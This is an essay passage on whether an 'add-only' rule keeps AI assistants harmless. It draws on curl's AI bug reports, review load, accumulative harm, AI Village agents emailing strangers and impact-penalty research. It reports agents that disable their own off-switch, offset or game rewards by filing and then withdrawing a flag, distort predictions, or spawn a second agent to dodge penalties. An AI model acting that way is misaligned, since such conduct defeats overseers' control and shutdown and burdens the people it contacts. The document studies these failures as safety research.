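The figures for spring 2026 come from Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Better AI tools probably explain more of the change than the end of the bounty does, because people from more than two dozen other projects told him they were seeing the same thing. Stenberg reported in *The pressure* (2026) that by late May curl was receiving more than one report a day. At seven a week and a 15% confirmation rate, about one report a week is genuine, compared with one every ten weeks in early 2025. Reports that are not vulnerabilities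 have also risen, from about two a week to about six.

A genuine report takes more time than a false one because the team has to reproduce the flaw, write a fix, work out when the mistake entered the code and publish an advisory. The team cannot ignore the reports, because it has to examine them to tell which are genuine. It also cannot dismiss every trivial flaw. Stenberg explains on his blog that if curl refuses to register a real one in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, the reporter can appeal and another body will register it.

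In July 2026 the project stopped taking reports for a month, except from paying customers. The break gives some idea of what the reports had displaced. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg says that the maintainers reviewed new features others had submitted, returned to parts of the code they had neglected and filled gaps in the documentation. They also went on holiday and let other issues pile up, so the comparison is imperfect.

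The reports also had real benefits. AI tools led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months. In September an AI scanner run by Anthropic found one of the worst flaws in years, which in rare conditions could let a hostile server run its own code on a user's machine. Of the 45 reports the same service produced in November, five described vulnerabilities, 36 described ordinary bugs, and only four were of no use. But Stenberg notes that AI tools tend to find bugs no user has run into. For many of these reports $b$ is positive but tiny, while $r$ is several hours of a maintainer's time.

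### Twice the code

A company can measure this kind of pressure better than a volunteer project can. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told them to double their output with AI within a year, and they did. The number of code changes proposed per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share of changes that reverted earlier ones did not rise.

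The total number of proposed changes grew 3.1-fold, partly because the firm had more active developers. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of proposed changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes grew 3.1-fold, and the share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so the number of unreviewed changes grew roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. Because the firm had more reviewers, the number of changes that received a written comment grew about 1.7-fold, far less than the total number of changes.

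He and colleagues see no sign of a sudden drop in quality. After an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. Slower damage would be harder to detect, since people revert a change only after they notice something wrong with it. The researchers also warn that they studied only one firm, and that its unlimited AI budgets and many new projects make it a favourable case. Their evidence suggests that the additions used up something scarce, but doesn't establish whether this left anyone worse off.

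The additions also cost money. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the firm's monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer who submitted changes.

### When AI relieves the bottleneck

AI can also save people time, in which case $\lambda r$ is negative. In the Swedish mammography trial, AI support greatly reduced radiologists' reading work. At the software firm, automated reviewers covered most of the changes that people no longer had time to review. curl also uses AI reviewers to supplement its human reviewers, and Stenberg says the project's code would be worse without the AI reviewers.

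An add-only rule would prevent some of these savings. The Swedish system saved time partly by dropping the second reader for many mammograms, and the software firm did so by letting some changes through without human approval. An add-only assistant at the medical practice can write a second opinion on every test result, but it cannot take a result off the doctor's list.

AI advice may save little effort if people still do all the work they did before. At AAAI-26, an artificial intelligence conference, authors and reviewers received AI-written reviews of submitted papers in addition to the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey in which 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper, yet each review was one more document to read.

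Some additions save work without removing anything. Stenberg asks people who report flaws to begin with a few sentences in their own words, and to include a script that triggers the flaw and a proposed fix. These make the report longer, but the maintainers would otherwise have to do the work themselves. The assistant at the practice could likewise put a two-line summary at the top of a ten-page hospital letter. Whether an addition uses or saves attention depends on what its reader would have had to do without it, which the add-only rule does not take into account.

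### Harming and failing to benefit

A defender of premise 4 can accept all these figures and still deny that they show any harm. A patient who would have used a clinic that the NHS never opened has gone without a benefit, and failing to benefit people is different from harming them. Most of us rely on this distinction when we say that someone who declines to pay for a stranger's operation has not harmed the stranger.

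The distinction is a problem for the simplest theory of harm, on which an event harms people if they would have been better off without it. The philosopher Ben Bradley gives a well-known example in *Doing Away with Harm* (2012). Batman buys golf clubs as a present for Robin but keeps them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had not kept the clubs, but it seems wrong to say Batman harmed him.

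The AI's missed chances are like this case, so the objection succeeds here. When the assistant tidies old notes, no patient is worse off than if it had done nothing. Perhaps no patient even missed out, because the prescriptions may have contained no dangerous combination. If missed chances counted as harm, almost every action would be harmful, since an agent could nearly always have done something better.

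Suppose the assistant's job is to check prescriptions, and the doctors have stopped checking them because they rely on it. If it tidies notes one night instead, patients lose a protection they would have had if the practice had never installed the assistant. Whether this counts as harm depends on the default action chosen for comparison, which any definition of counterfactual harm has to specify.

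Displacement is more like a case where Batman posts the clubs to Robin and a thief takes them on the way. Robin still ends up without golf clubs, but now the thief has harmed him by cutting off a benefit that was coming from someone else. Similarly, the second patient was about to get the last blood-test appointment, and we can trace the delay from the assistant's proposal to the doctor's decision and the full calendar.

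The defender can reply that the thief broke a rule, whereas nobody had promised the second patient the appointment. A shopper who buys the last loaf does nothing wrong, even though the next customer goes without bread. This is a good reason not to blame the assistant. But if the second patient has a serious infection and the delay makes it worse, the patient is just as ill whether or not anyone broke a rule. The argument for the add-only rule is about how much harm an agent can do, so the size of the loss matters more than whether the patient has grounds for complaint.

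The people who lose out can't always be identified. At curl, they were the maintainers, who lost evenings, and other contributors, who waited longer for reviews. In the NHS, nobody can name the patients who lost the 5.00 million QALYs, and Naci told Euronews (2024) that the researchers had not linked the loss to any specific care. The loss came through thousands of local spending decisions, which makes it harder to measure, but it is still a harm and not just a missed chance. Similarly, a factory that pollutes a river can harm people even if no doctor can tell which illnesses it caused. An expert who commented on the drug study for the Science Media Centre took this view, arguing that policymakers should "do no harm to population health" just as doctors should do no harm to the patient in front of them.

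The NHS figure also combines two kinds of loss, because new drugs can displace existing services or services that would otherwise have started. A patient whose clinic closes and a patient whose clinic never opens are both worse off than they would have been without the spending on new drugs, and their losses can be equally large. Some people would call only the first loss harm, because only that patient had the service to begin with.

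The defender could still define harm to exclude every displaced benefit. Premise 4 would then avoid this objection, but the conclusion would rule out much less. An agent could fill every appointment at the practice with mildly useful tests, leave sicker patients waiting for weeks, and still count as having harmed nobody.

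## How small additions add up to a large harm

Premise 5 is that if each addition is harmless, all of them together are harmless. "Harmless" could mean that an addition would do no harm if it were the only one, or that it does no harm when added to everything already there.

On the second reading, the premise is simple arithmetic. Write $H_k$ for the total harm after $k$ additions, with $H_0=0$. The $k$-th addition contributes $H_k-H_{k-1}$, and the contributions always sum to the total:

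$$H_n=(H_1-H_0)+(H_2-H_1)+\dots+(H_n-H_{n-1}).$$

If every bracket is zero, so is $H_n$. But a doctor who checks one of the assistant's notes doesn't see the thousands before it, so in practice people judge additions on the first reading. The premise is false on that reading, and the size of the error depends on how the total grows.

### Three ways for harm to grow

Harm can grow in proportion to the number of additions. A flight from London to New York emits about one tonne of carbon dioxide per passenger, and Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, estimates the damage at tens of dollars. A thousand such trips do roughly a thousand times as much damage, because each is tiny compared with the world's emissions. Here the total harm is the sum of the individual harms, so checking each addition separately gives the right answer as long as somebody also counts them.

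Harm can also grow faster than the number of additions, as it sometimes does with prescriptions. Lapi and colleagues (2013) studied nearly half a million British patients who took drugs for high blood pressure. Adding an anti-inflammatory painkiller such as ibuprofen to one common type of blood-pressure drug, or to a diuretic, was not linked to more kidney injuries. Patients who took all three had a 31% higher rate of kidney injury, and the rate was 82% higher in the first month. The number of possible combinations also grows much faster than the number of drugs. Going from five drugs to ten raises the number of pairs from 10 to 45 and the number of groups of three from 10 to 120. Most combinations are safe, but each new drug adds more chances of a harmful one than the drug before it.

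In the third pattern, additions cause no harm until their total passes a threshold. The American airline Comair scheduled its crews with an old program that could record at most 32,768 changes in a month. In December 2004, a winter storm forced the airline to enter far more changes than usual. The program reached its limit and stopped working, and Comair cancelled all of its roughly 1,100 flights on Christmas Day. Every entry was correct, including the last, so checking them individually would not have revealed the problem, but tracking the monthly total could have.

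### Acts that seem to make no difference

Philosophers have mostly discussed such cases to decide who has done wrong. In *Harm to Others* (1984), the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg called them *accumulative harms*. His main example was air pollution, where one car's exhaust harms nobody but a whole city's exhaust harms people. Because driving is useful, Feinberg thought the law should limit total pollution and divide the allowance among polluters, rather than forbid every contribution. A driver or factory would then do wrong by exceeding its share.

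Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, published the same year, contains a harder case, the Harmless Torturers. In Nefsky's version, from *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, a victim is wired to a machine with a dial, and each of a thousand torturers turns the dial up by one notch. No single notch makes a difference the victim can feel, but by the end the victim is in agony. Each torturer can say the pain would have been just as bad without their turn of the dial.

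Parfit suggested that an act that harms no one can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Nefsky asks what makes an act part of that set. If one torturer's turn of a dial makes no difference to the victim's pain, that torturer can deny belonging to the group that caused it.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, tries to show that each act does count, using the example of a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever 25 have been sold. If the shop sells 67 in a day, the butcher orders two crates, and would have ordered two after selling 66, so no customer that day made a difference. If the shop sells 75, the butcher orders three crates, but would have ordered only two after selling 74, so any one customer could have spared 25 chickens by buying something else.

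A customer does not know the day's total in advance. If all remainders are equally likely, there is a 1 in 25 chance that the total will be a multiple of 25, so the expected number of extra chickens raised and killed is

$$\frac{24}{25}\times 0+\frac{1}{25}\times 25=1.$$

The size of the crate doesn't change the expected harm of a purchase. If the butcher orders $T$ chickens for every $T$ sold, most purchases change nothing, but each has a $1/T$ chance of causing $T$ deaths, so the expected number of deaths per purchase is still one.

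Kagan then argues that the torture machine works in the same way. Suppose somebody asks the victim after each notch, "Are you in pain?" The answer is "no" at the start and "yes" at the end, so it must change at some notch, and that notch affected how the victim felt. As with the sum of brackets at the start of this section, if the total is positive, at least one bracket must be positive. A torturer who does not know which notches matter therefore risks increasing the victim's pain with each one.

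Julia Nefsky criticized both halves of the argument in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011). She replied that a chicken farm probably produces as many chickens as its space and money allow. If one butcher orders fewer, the distributor may look for another customer. The chance of changing the farm's output could then be far below $1/T$.

Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, concede that a threshold does not guarantee Kagan's result. In an example they cite from the philosopher Mark Budolfson, a man prints 20,000 T-shirts every month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and would print more only if sales passed 18,000. One extra sale has almost no chance of making him print more. But they argue that real chicken farming is different. An economic estimate implies that if Americans bought a million more chickens at many shops over a week,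 farms would produce about 760,000 more. The expected effects of the separate purchases have to add up to that figure, so they average 0.76 chickens each. Some purchases may matter much less than others, but a typical customer has no reason to think theirs does.

Their argument has some force even in a case designed to defeat it. Andrew Chignell describes a restaurant chain that has not changed its monthly order for ten years and would reduce it only after an unusual fall in sales. Isaacs and colleagues calculate that buying a whole chicken's worth of sandwiches there still adds more than 0.08 chickens in expectation. Norcross, who has defended the same kind of calculation as Kagan, also argues that the attacks on it fail.

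Nefsky's second objection is that the victim might say "no" at one notch of pain and "yes" at the next, and still truthfully report that the two feel the same. Spiekermann agrees and compares pain to colour. A row of patches can run from green to orange even though no one can tell any two neighbours apart. If each notch can feel the same as the next while the first and last feel different, felt pain does not behave like a number, and we cannot subtract the pain at one notch from the pain at the next. Spiekermann instead asks whether an act could make a felt difference together with a few others. If the victim always notices two extra notches but never one, each torturer belongs to pairs whose combined acts make a felt difference.

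This second dispute has little bearing on most of the harms here. We can count operations, cancelled flights and hours of a maintainer's evening, so the brackets do add up and some additions must be harmful. The dispute about chickens matters more. If a system has slack, as the T-shirt printer does, almost every addition may have an expected harm near zero until the slack runs out. An agent that considers only its next action would then see no reason to stop until very late.

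### Why an AI might add so much

Small additions add up to a large harm only when there are many of them, and an AI may make many partly because people do. *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (Adams, Converse and colleagues, 2021) reports eight experiments on how people try to improve things. One used a Lego structure whose roof rested on a single block at one corner. Participants could earn a dollar by making it strong enough to hold a brick, but each piece they added cost ten cents. The best solution was to remove the corner block so that the roof sat on the wide layer below. Only 41% of participants removed it, compared with 61% when the instructions mentioned that removing pieces was free.

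Many people overlooked the better solution rather than rejecting it. They were more likely to miss such solutions when they had only one attempt or had something else to keep in mind.

In *More is More*, Santagata and De Nobili (2024) looked for the same tendency in language models that are now long out of date. One task was to make two Lego towers, one five bricks high and the other four, the same height using as few pieces as possible. Adding a brick and removing one are equally good answers. Other tasks were to change a sandwich recipe that included a banana and to improve a soup.

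| Share of answers that only added something | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Lego towers | 76% | 100% | 2% |
| Sandwich with a banana | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Soup with 5 ingredients | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Soup with 30 ingredients | 77% | 93% | 0% |
| Soup with 50 ingredients | 28% | 3% | 0% |

The paper's abstract reports a significant preference for adding in all the models, but the results are more mixed. Llama removed a brick 98% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually took out the banana and then added something else, while the other two models mostly only took it out. When asked to improve their own summaries of a text, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude usually shortened them. Adding to a soup with five ingredients is also sensible. Santagata and De Nobili told the models to imagine being "a regular person" in a scientific study, so some of the answers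 may have imitated what a person would say.

Uhler and colleagues (2024) compared 588 people with GPT-4 more directly and found that the model had a stronger tendency to add. People added less often when removing was the quicker solution, but GPT-4 did not. Evidence on more recent coding agents points the other way. In the *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* benchmark, agents created unrequested new files much less often than they made unintended changes to existing code, so today's agents may not share GPT-3.5's habits.

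Under an add-only rule, the agent's preferences matter less because it can't remove anything. It can suggest more ingredients or attach a warning about the banana, but it can't take the banana out of the sandwich.

### Hundreds of thank-you emails

An agent's instructions can also make it add too much. In AI Village, a public project, staff set goals for AI agents that each have a computer and an email account. In the week of Christmas 2025, the staff asked ten agents to do "as many (and as wonderful!) acts of kindness as you can". An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

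AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), a summary written by one of Anthropic's Claude models, reports that the agents sent hundreds of thank-you emails to programmers, teachers and other strangers. They checked carefully that each email had been sent, but paid less attention to whether recipients welcomed it. Guido van Rossum, who created the Python programming language, replied "Stop." By Christmas Day the agents had counted 157 acts of kindness and received one clearly warm reply, from a business that repairs cane chairs.

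Another email went to Rob Pike, one of the creators of the programming language Go. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, traced how the agent found Pike's address in the records of a software project. The email thanked Pike for showing that good solutions often come from "removing complexity rather than adding it". Pike wrote that he could not remember being so angry. Staff at the project running the agents then told them not to send unsolicited emails, though Adam Binksmith, one of that project's founders, thought the emails had wasted very little time.

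Binksmith was probably right about the time. If each email took a minute to read and delete, a few hundred took a few hours in total, spread over a few hundred people. But that total is small only because few projects were doing this. If a thousand organisations each sent Pike one email, each could truthfully say that it had taken a minute of his time, but he would lose almost 17 hours in total. Willison wanted a person to review every email before it was sent. That would have caught the factual errors in an earlier batch of about 300 from the same project, but a reviewer who saw only the polite note to Pike might well have approved it.

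### A skill that fades

Some harm builds up gradually in the people who use an AI's additions. Doctors might become worse at finding polyps after colonoscopy software has drawn thousands of boxes on their screens, though no single box could have that effect.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied this at four centres in Poland that introduced the software in late 2021. The centres then used it on some days and not on others, so the team could compare how doctors performed without it in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

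| | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

Doctors working without the software found these precancerous polyps in 6 fewer patients per 100 than before, with a margin of error from about 2 to about 10. In the last row, doctors who had the software on did no better than they had before it arrived, though anyone who compared only the two later groups would conclude that it helped. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit in earlier trials may have a similar explanation, if using the software had already made their doctors worse at working without it.

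The study is weak evidence that the software caused the decline. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and Venet Osmani, an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), thought the heavier workload could explain the decline. The later patients were also slightly younger, though the decline remained after the team adjusted for age and sex. The decline was largest at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck. The average number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, did not change.

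Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. The doctors may instead have paid less attention on days without the software, which would be easier to reverse. A trial that alternated longer periods with and without the software could help separate these explanations.

If the effect is real, it is easy to overlook. A doctor who misses a polyp does not know it, and the centre's records look normal. While the software is on, it also hides part of the loss. Turning it off would not restore the old detection rate straight away, even though the software never changed a record.

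### Slow losses across a society

Some researchers think that whole societies could suffer losses like this. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could lead to human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. In a *decisive* catastrophe, a very capable system causes the damage in one overwhelming event, such as a takeover. In an *accumulative* one, many smaller harms, including manipulation, weakened security, mass surveillance and loss of trust, weaken the institutions that help a society recover from shocks. Eventually the society collapses after a shock it could once have survived. This combines the second and third growth patterns, since the harms make one another worse and the collapse comes only after a threshold.

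*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a less visible route to harm, in which no AI system needs to seek power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. They need people less when AI can fill these roles more cheaply. For instance, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, much as some oil-rich states can ignore theirs. Each replacement may look sensible to whoever makes it, and those who hold back fall behind their competitors. The paper argues that people could permanently lose their influence over society as a result.

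Both accounts face the objection that people notice problems and respond to them. Societies have passed laws against pollution, and an AI that does what its users want could warn them that they were losing influence and help them organise. People who lost their jobs would not necessarily lose power, because they could still vote and own shares in the companies that replaced them. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these protections would last, since votes and property rights depend on governments that would need their citizens less and less. Their argument is plausible, but it relies on several trends continuing for a long time without a strong enough response. Kasirzadeh's account is hard to test in advance, because nobody knows where the threshold lies or how close we are to it.

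Neither account depends on AI systems deleting anything, but they involve additive actions to different degrees. Manipulation and surveillance mostly work by adding messages and records, so an add-only agent could do both. Some of the security failures in Kasirzadeh's account would involve sabotage, which a strict add-only rule could prevent. Gradual disempowerment is mainly about AI replacing people, and humans rather than AI systems do the removing. An add-only assistant at the medical practice could draft every letter and summarise every test result without changing an old record, and the practice might then decide not to hire a new receptionist when the current one retires.

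## How impact measures score an addition

An add-only rule depends only on the kind of action an agent takes, whereas an impact measure scores the action's effects. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) hoped that an AI penalized for its impact would leave most of the world alone even if its goal was simple or dangerous.

Most proposals have the same form. After each action, the agent receives

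$$r-\beta\,d(s;s'),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s$ is the actual state, $s'$ is the baseline state and $d$ is the deviation measure. The weight $\beta$ sets how much reward it takes to justify a given amount of change. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, illustrate it with two tasks. In one, an agent could cross a room slightly faster by walking through a vase. In the other, it has to make an omelette, which means breaking eggs. Both breakages are permanent, so a flat ban on permanent changes would also ban omelettes. With a suitable $\beta$, the penalty outweighs the moment saved by breaking the vase but not the reward for the omelette.

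### Three baselines and their faults

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started work. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a small simulated sushi restaurant, where a belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent earned its reward for reaching a certain square, a task unrelated to the sushi. With this baseline, it took the dish off the belt because the starting state could not be restored once the customer had eaten the sushi. Researchers call this fault *interference*. An assistant at the medical practice with the same baseline would lose reward whenever a patient recovered permanently, so it would have a reason to prevent permanent recoveries.

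The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent gains nothing by interfering. But suppose the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls off the end and breaks. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the rescued vase counts as a change, and the penalty continues for as long as the vase stays whole. In tests, several versions of the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, a fault called *offsetting*. Arbital's *Low impact*, an early discussion of the idea, describes a hypothetical AI that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the death rate where it was.

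*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction* baseline to prevent this. The baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Using it penalizes the agent for each change only once, when it makes the change, and never for doing nothing. After rescuing the vase, the agent has no further penalty to avoid, so it leaves the vase alone.

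The stepwise baseline misses delayed effects, however. When an agent puts a vase *on* the belt, nothing breaks yet. When the vase later falls, it was already on the belt before the agent's latest action, so it would have fallen even if the agent had skipped that action. The breakage therefore adds no penalty. The usual remedy is to project both the actual state and the baseline forward with inaction rollouts. The vase breaks only in the rollout from the actual state, so the agent is penalized when it puts the vase on the belt.

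Rollouts have their own flaw, which *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates with an agent going to the shops. The agent has to open the front door to leave the house, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout predicts this, so the agent receives the penalty for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. Closing the door behind it would save the vase but wouldn't cancel the penalty, and leaving the door open adds no further penalty. The agent therefore has no incentive to close the door, so it leaves for the shops and the vase breaks.

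They advise going back to the inaction baseline, under which closing the door does lower the agent's penalty, and using the task reward to prevent harmful offsetting. An agent that earns reward for as long as the rescued vase is intact has no reason to put it back on the belt. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that many tasks have no clear finished state to reward. An agent that keeps earning reward after its task is done also has a reason to avoid being switched off.

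### Lost options and gained options

The deviation measure turns the difference between two states into a number. One option is to check whether the agent can still return to the baseline state. This treats all permanent changes alike, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking more. In one test, the agent had to push a box out of its way and could not fully undo the move, whichever direction it chose. The penalty was the same both ways, so the agent took the shorter route, which left the box permanently stuck in a corner.

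*Relative reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed instead, counts how many states the agent can no longer reach. Let $R(x;y)$ be the highest probability with which the agent can ever get from state $x$ to state $y$, and let $N$ be the number of possible states. Then

$$d_{RR}(s;s')=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big).$$

Each term compares how reachable a state is from the baseline and from the actual state. Taking the maximum with zero means only losses of reachability count. Unlike this *undiscounted* version, the discounted one treats a state as less reachable the longer it takes to reach, so even a change the agent could undo gets a small penalty.

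*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its real task. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the reward the agent could expect on goal $i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued that goal as well as it could. Its total reward for the action is

$$r(s,a)-\beta\,\frac{\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\text{no-op})\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\text{no-op})}.$$

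The measure can detect a broken machine even when the auxiliary goals are random, because the breakage makes most goals in a factory harder to achieve. In one of the 2019 tests, five random goals were enough to stop the agent from wedging the box.

The vertical bars in the formula denote absolute value, so a gain is penalized as much as a loss of the same size. Suppose the assistant at the practice has two auxiliary goals and could earn 10 points on each if it did nothing. A new search index would raise one of those scores from 10 to 14, and a corrupted index would lower it from 10 to 6. The penalty before weighting is $4/20=0.2$ in both cases.

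Turner and colleagues penalize an agent for gaining ability as well as losing it. Suppose an agent's owners are about to switch it off. Hiding in the factory would leave it better able to pursue every goal than being off would, so a measure that counted only losses would not penalize hiding. In their tests, AUP, which counts both gains and losses, passed all five small simulated environments, while a variant that counted only losses disabled its own off-switch. But Krakovna and colleagues warn that counting gains can also hold an agent back from making desirable changes.

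### Removable, permanent and option-widening additions

In these formulas, an addition's score depends on whether the agent can undo the addition and on what else the agent can do once it is in place. The formulas contain no terms for adding or deleting.

| Addition | Relative reachability (undiscounted) | AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Removable, such as a draft the agent can delete | Zero | Small if removal is quick |
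| Permanent, such as a letter already posted | Above zero, because at least the old state is lost | Above zero if it helps or hinders any auxiliary goal |
| Option-widening, such as a key the agent can hand back | Zero | Above zero, as much as for an equal loss |

An impact measure based on which states the agent can still reach conflicts with the add-only rule, because it penalizes additions that the agent itself cannot remove. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, two vases have four possible states (both whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, both broken). Breaking the first vase puts two of the four out of reach, for a score of 1/2. An assistant that can file two notes but cannot remove them also has four possible states. Filing the first note makes two of them unreachable, the one with no notes and the one with only the second note. The score is again 1/2, so the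 measure treats filing a note under an add-only rule as being as damaging as breaking a vase.

If the assistant could delete its own notes, the score would fall to zero. Removing its ability to delete, which is meant to make it safer, therefore gives each of its additions a worse score. A designer could reduce this conflict by adding to the model a receptionist who removes notes on request, since the old state would then be reachable again.

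Both measures also track the agent's own abilities, a criticism that *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, discussed below, makes of AUP and the 2020 method. A patient's loss affects the score only if it changes what the agent could bring about. Suppose an addition leaves a patient in pain over a weekend, and the patient then recovers completely. The agent can still reach every state it could reach before, so the undiscounted score for the pain is zero.

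Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe Stuart Armstrong's argument that an agent could avoid the penalty on gains by adding a second agent to the world and letting it acquire the new abilities. The first agent's abilities would hardly change, so its penalty would stay small. This works only if the first agent does not control the second, because otherwise the second agent's abilities would count as the first agent's. Adding a second agent does not avoid a penalty on losses as directly, although a more powerful agent can do more damage while keeping its own options open.

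### One flag and one operation

A small example shows how much the score depends on these choices. An assistant has found a possible tumour and can flag it to a doctor. The three states are U (unflagged), F (flagged) and S (surgery done).

| State | If the assistant does nothing | What else it can do |
|---|---|---|
| U | Stays U | Flag the finding, which leads to F |
| F | The doctor operates, which leads to S | Withdraw the flag, which leads to U |
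| S | Stays S | Nothing |

From U or F the assistant can reach all three states, and from S it can reach only S.

Suppose the measure is undiscounted relative reachability with the stepwise baseline and no rollouts. When the assistant flags the finding, the actual state is F and the baseline is U. Every state can be reached from both, so the score is zero. The assistant then does nothing and the doctor operates. The actual state is now S, and so is the baseline, because the baseline assumes the assistant did nothing at that step, which is what it did. The score is zero again and stays at zero, even though the flag led to an irreversible operation on the patient.

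With the inaction baseline, the comparison is always with U, where the finding would have stayed unflagged. Once the doctor has operated, the terms for U, F and S give

$$d_{RR}(\text{S};\text{U})=\tfrac13\big[(1-0)+(1-0)+(1-1)\big]=\tfrac23.$$

Rollouts let the stepwise baseline register the operation at the moment of flagging. The agent averages reachability over the projected future and gives the state $k$ steps ahead a weight of $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the present state has a weight of 0.1 and all later states together have 0.9. If the assistant flags and then does nothing, the projected states are F, S, S and so on. It can get back to U from the first of these and from none of the others, so the average reachability of U is 0.1, and the same is true of F. From the baseline, where the finding stays unflagged, every state is always reachable. The flag therefore scores

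$$\tfrac13\big[(1-0.1)+(1-0.1)+(1-1)\big]=0.6.$$

If the assistant has second thoughts and withdraws the flag before the doctor operates, the totals are as follows.

| What the assistant does | Stepwise, no rollouts | Stepwise, with rollouts | Inaction from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags and leaves it | 0 | 0.6 | 2/3 at every step after surgery |
| Flags, then withdraws | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

The middle column shows the same problem as the open door. The assistant has already been penalized for the operation, so preventing it does not reduce the penalty. If gains count too, as they do in AUP, withdrawing the flag increases the penalty. The baseline is now that the operation goes ahead, and withdrawing the flag keeps two more states reachable than that baseline does. This adds 2/3, so the assistant's total penalty is about 1.27 if it prevents the surgery and 0.6 if it lets the surgery go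 ahead.

Only the inaction baseline rewards the assistant for withdrawing a flag. If the assistant earns its task reward when it files a flag, it can file one, collect the reward and withdraw the flag before the doctor reads it. This does no harm if the tumour is harmless, but if it is dangerous, the doctor misses a warning that mattered, as when the agent in the vase example puts the vase back on the belt.

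The 0.6 also depends on what the assistant believes about the doctor. Suppose the doctor operates with probability $p$ at each step while the flag is up. Averaging over the possible futures, the score becomes

$$\frac23\cdot\frac{0.9\,p}{0.1+0.9\,p}.$$

This is 0.6 when the doctor always operates at once, 0.32 when $p$ is 10%, about 0.06 when $p$ is 1%, and zero if the doctor ignores flags. The same note can thus count as a serious side effect or as none. UK Biobank could have estimated such a probability because it followed up the volunteers it wrote to, but few medical practices could. Naiff and Goel add that an agent scored by its own predictions has an incentive to distort them. Here, the agent could lower its impact score by predicting that nobody reads its notes.

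The score doesn't depend on whether the operation was a good idea. With the same three states and the same doctor, the flag scores 0.6 whether the operation is pointless or saves the patient's life.

### The SafeLife experiments

The early tests took place in worlds with at most a few dozen states. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, an environment based on the Game of Life whose boards have billions of possible states. In three of their four tasks, the agent earned reward for creating grey cells in marked areas, which makes these experiments an early test of an impact measure on agents whose job is to add things. The board also held patterns of green cells that were unrelated to the task, and the side-effect score measured how much these patterns differed at the end from what they would have been without the agent.

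Learning hundreds of auxiliary goals on such a board would take too long, so the researchers used just one. The agent first moved around at random for 100,000 steps. A small neural network then learned to compress what the agent had seen into a single number, and the auxiliary goal was to raise that number, which had no particular meaning. The researchers compared this agent with one trained by the same method but without a penalty.

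| Task | Side effects, as a share of the ordinary agent's | Reward, compared with the ordinary agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | 27.8% | Higher |
| Create cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells, with sources of new yellow cells | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

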